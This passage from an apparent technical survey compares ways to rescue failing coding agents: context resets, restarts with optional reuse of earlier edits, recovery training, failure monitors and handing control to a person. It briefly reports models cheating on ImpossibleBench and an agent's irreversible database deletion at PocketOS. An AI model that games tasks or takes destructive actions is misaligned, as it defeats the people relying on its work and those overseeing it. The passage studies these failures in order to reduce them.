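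They tested a fresh context on four bugs that GPT-5.6 Luna had solved in none of 20 earlier attempts with a limit of 30 calls and in one of 20 with a limit of 60. After three invalid tool calls in a row, the harness deleted the conversation but kept the edited files, then gave a new copy of the model the bug report and a short summary of the changes. Repeated formatting errors ended 18 of 20 attempts without this reset and none of the 20 with it. All 20 attempts with the reset ran to the 60-call limit.

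The treated attempts solved none of the bugs and the untreated ones solved one, while the average cost rose by 56.7 percent. Judged only by formatting errors, the treatment would have looked completely successful. The trial doesn't rule out a benefit on easier tasks, because the model had little chance of solving these four bugs. The reset also left any earlier wrong edits in the files.

### Keeping the edits without the conversation

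Wang and colleagues had better results when they restarted the agent and let it choose whether to use the old edits. When their monitor predicts failure, the harness lets the agent finish its current edit, then stops the run. A new run starts with the original files, an empty transcript and a tool that can display, apply or remove the old edits. The prompt describes those edits as unverified work from a stopped attempt.

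They compared this with an ordinary restart on Qwen3.6-27B, using a setting that interrupted about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. The table converts their percentages into counts per 1,000 runs.

| Per 1,000 runs | Ordinary restart | Restart with optional edits |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs interrupted | 228 | 228 |
| Of these, succeeded after the restart | 46 | 66 |
| Successful runs interrupted by mistake | 160 | 160 |
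| Of these, failed after the restart | 44 | 14 |
| Net gain in successes | 2 | 52 |

The success rate rose from 66.6 to 71.8 percent with the optional edits but only to 66.8 percent with an ordinary restart. More of the improvement came from limiting the damage from false alarms than from turning more failures into successes. When a false alarm interrupted a run that was about to succeed, that run often contained good edits, which the new run could reuse.

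The edits also raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B by up to 4 points and that of Gemma 4 31B by up to 3. All these gains were measured on one benchmark with one harness. The edits increased Qwen3.6-27B's token use by 43.8 percent, compared with 18.2 percent for ordinary restarts.

This result seems to conflict with Verma's finding that models do worse when they see a failed program. However, Verma put the failed program in the prompt, while here the agent starts the new run without it and decides whether to look at it. Verma's models were also smaller and wrote only short functions, so there was little work worth saving.

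### Training agents to recover

These remedies all work around the model's habits. Training could change those habits, as SCoRe did for models reviewing their own mathematics answers. The evidence for agents is more indirect. DeLoop trains agents to avoid repetition, but an agent can stop repeating itself and still fail, as Gumaan's runs showed. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, AgentDebugger-4B, to find errors in other agents' runs. *AgentDebug* reports that it does this better than GPT-4.1, but the agent still has to act on the diagnosis.

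One difficulty is deciding which steps to reward. If training uses only the final result, every step in a failed run is penalised equally, including sensible ones. The drop in *V* at a step would be a much better guide. In an environment without randomness, this drop is the negative of the action's advantage, the reinforcement-learning term for how much better or worse an action is than the agent's average choice at that point. But measuring it would take hundreds of continuations for every failed run, which is hardly practical in training, and using judges' labels would usually penalise the wrong step.

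Wang and colleagues trained their monitor with a signal that is easier to obtain. They replayed each run's commands and recorded how many of the failing tests the unfinished patch had made pass at each point. The same measure could help train agents, but it would miss the decisive early moment that Shen and colleagues found, because an agent that has only read files has not yet changed any test result.

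### Handing over to a person

An agent may be stuck because it lacks a permission, the skill to do the task, or a fact that only the user knows. More attempts are then unlikely to help, and the agent should stop and explain the problem to someone who can solve it. Giving agents this option also greatly reduced cheating by two of the models in *ImpossibleBench*.

Handing control back to the user too often defeats the purpose of using an agent. Nanda and colleagues noticed that Wink's advice sometimes led an agent to end its turn and ask the user a question. They considered the interventions justified but the extra questions undesirable.

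Wang and colleagues built a monitor and used its alarms to restart the agent. The table gives an idea of the tradeoff if each alarm on Qwen3.6-27B had gone to a person instead, with results per 1,000 runs at two settings.

| Setting | Runs handed over | Would have failed | Would have succeeded | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 134 | 102 | 32 | 232 |
| Sensitive | 388 | 228 | 160 | 106 |

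At the cautious setting, about one handover in four is unnecessary, and the monitor misses most failures. The sensitive setting catches 126 more failures but adds 128 unnecessary handovers, so it is worthwhile only if missing a failure is at least slightly worse than interrupting a person unnecessarily.

More generally, let *s* be the chance that the run will fail, *W* the cost of letting a failing run continue and *F* the cost of an unnecessary handover. Handing over is better when *s* · *W* > (1 − *s*)*F*, or

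*s* > *F* / (*F* + *W*)

In a made-up example, if an unnecessary handover wastes $10 of someone's time and a missed failure wastes $10 of computing, the agent should hand over when failure is more likely than success. If a missed failure could do $990 of damage, the agent should hand over when the risk of failure is above 1 percent. This assumes that the agent can reach the person in time for them to prevent the loss.

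A monitor that checks every few steps may be too slow to stop an action that can't be undone, such as the database deletion at PocketOS, so the harness has to hold the request until a person approves it. Approval steps can fail too, and developers surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) reported failures caused by mistakes in the approval code. A team can test its approval step in a sandbox by having the agent request a deletion, refusing the request, and checking that the data is still there.
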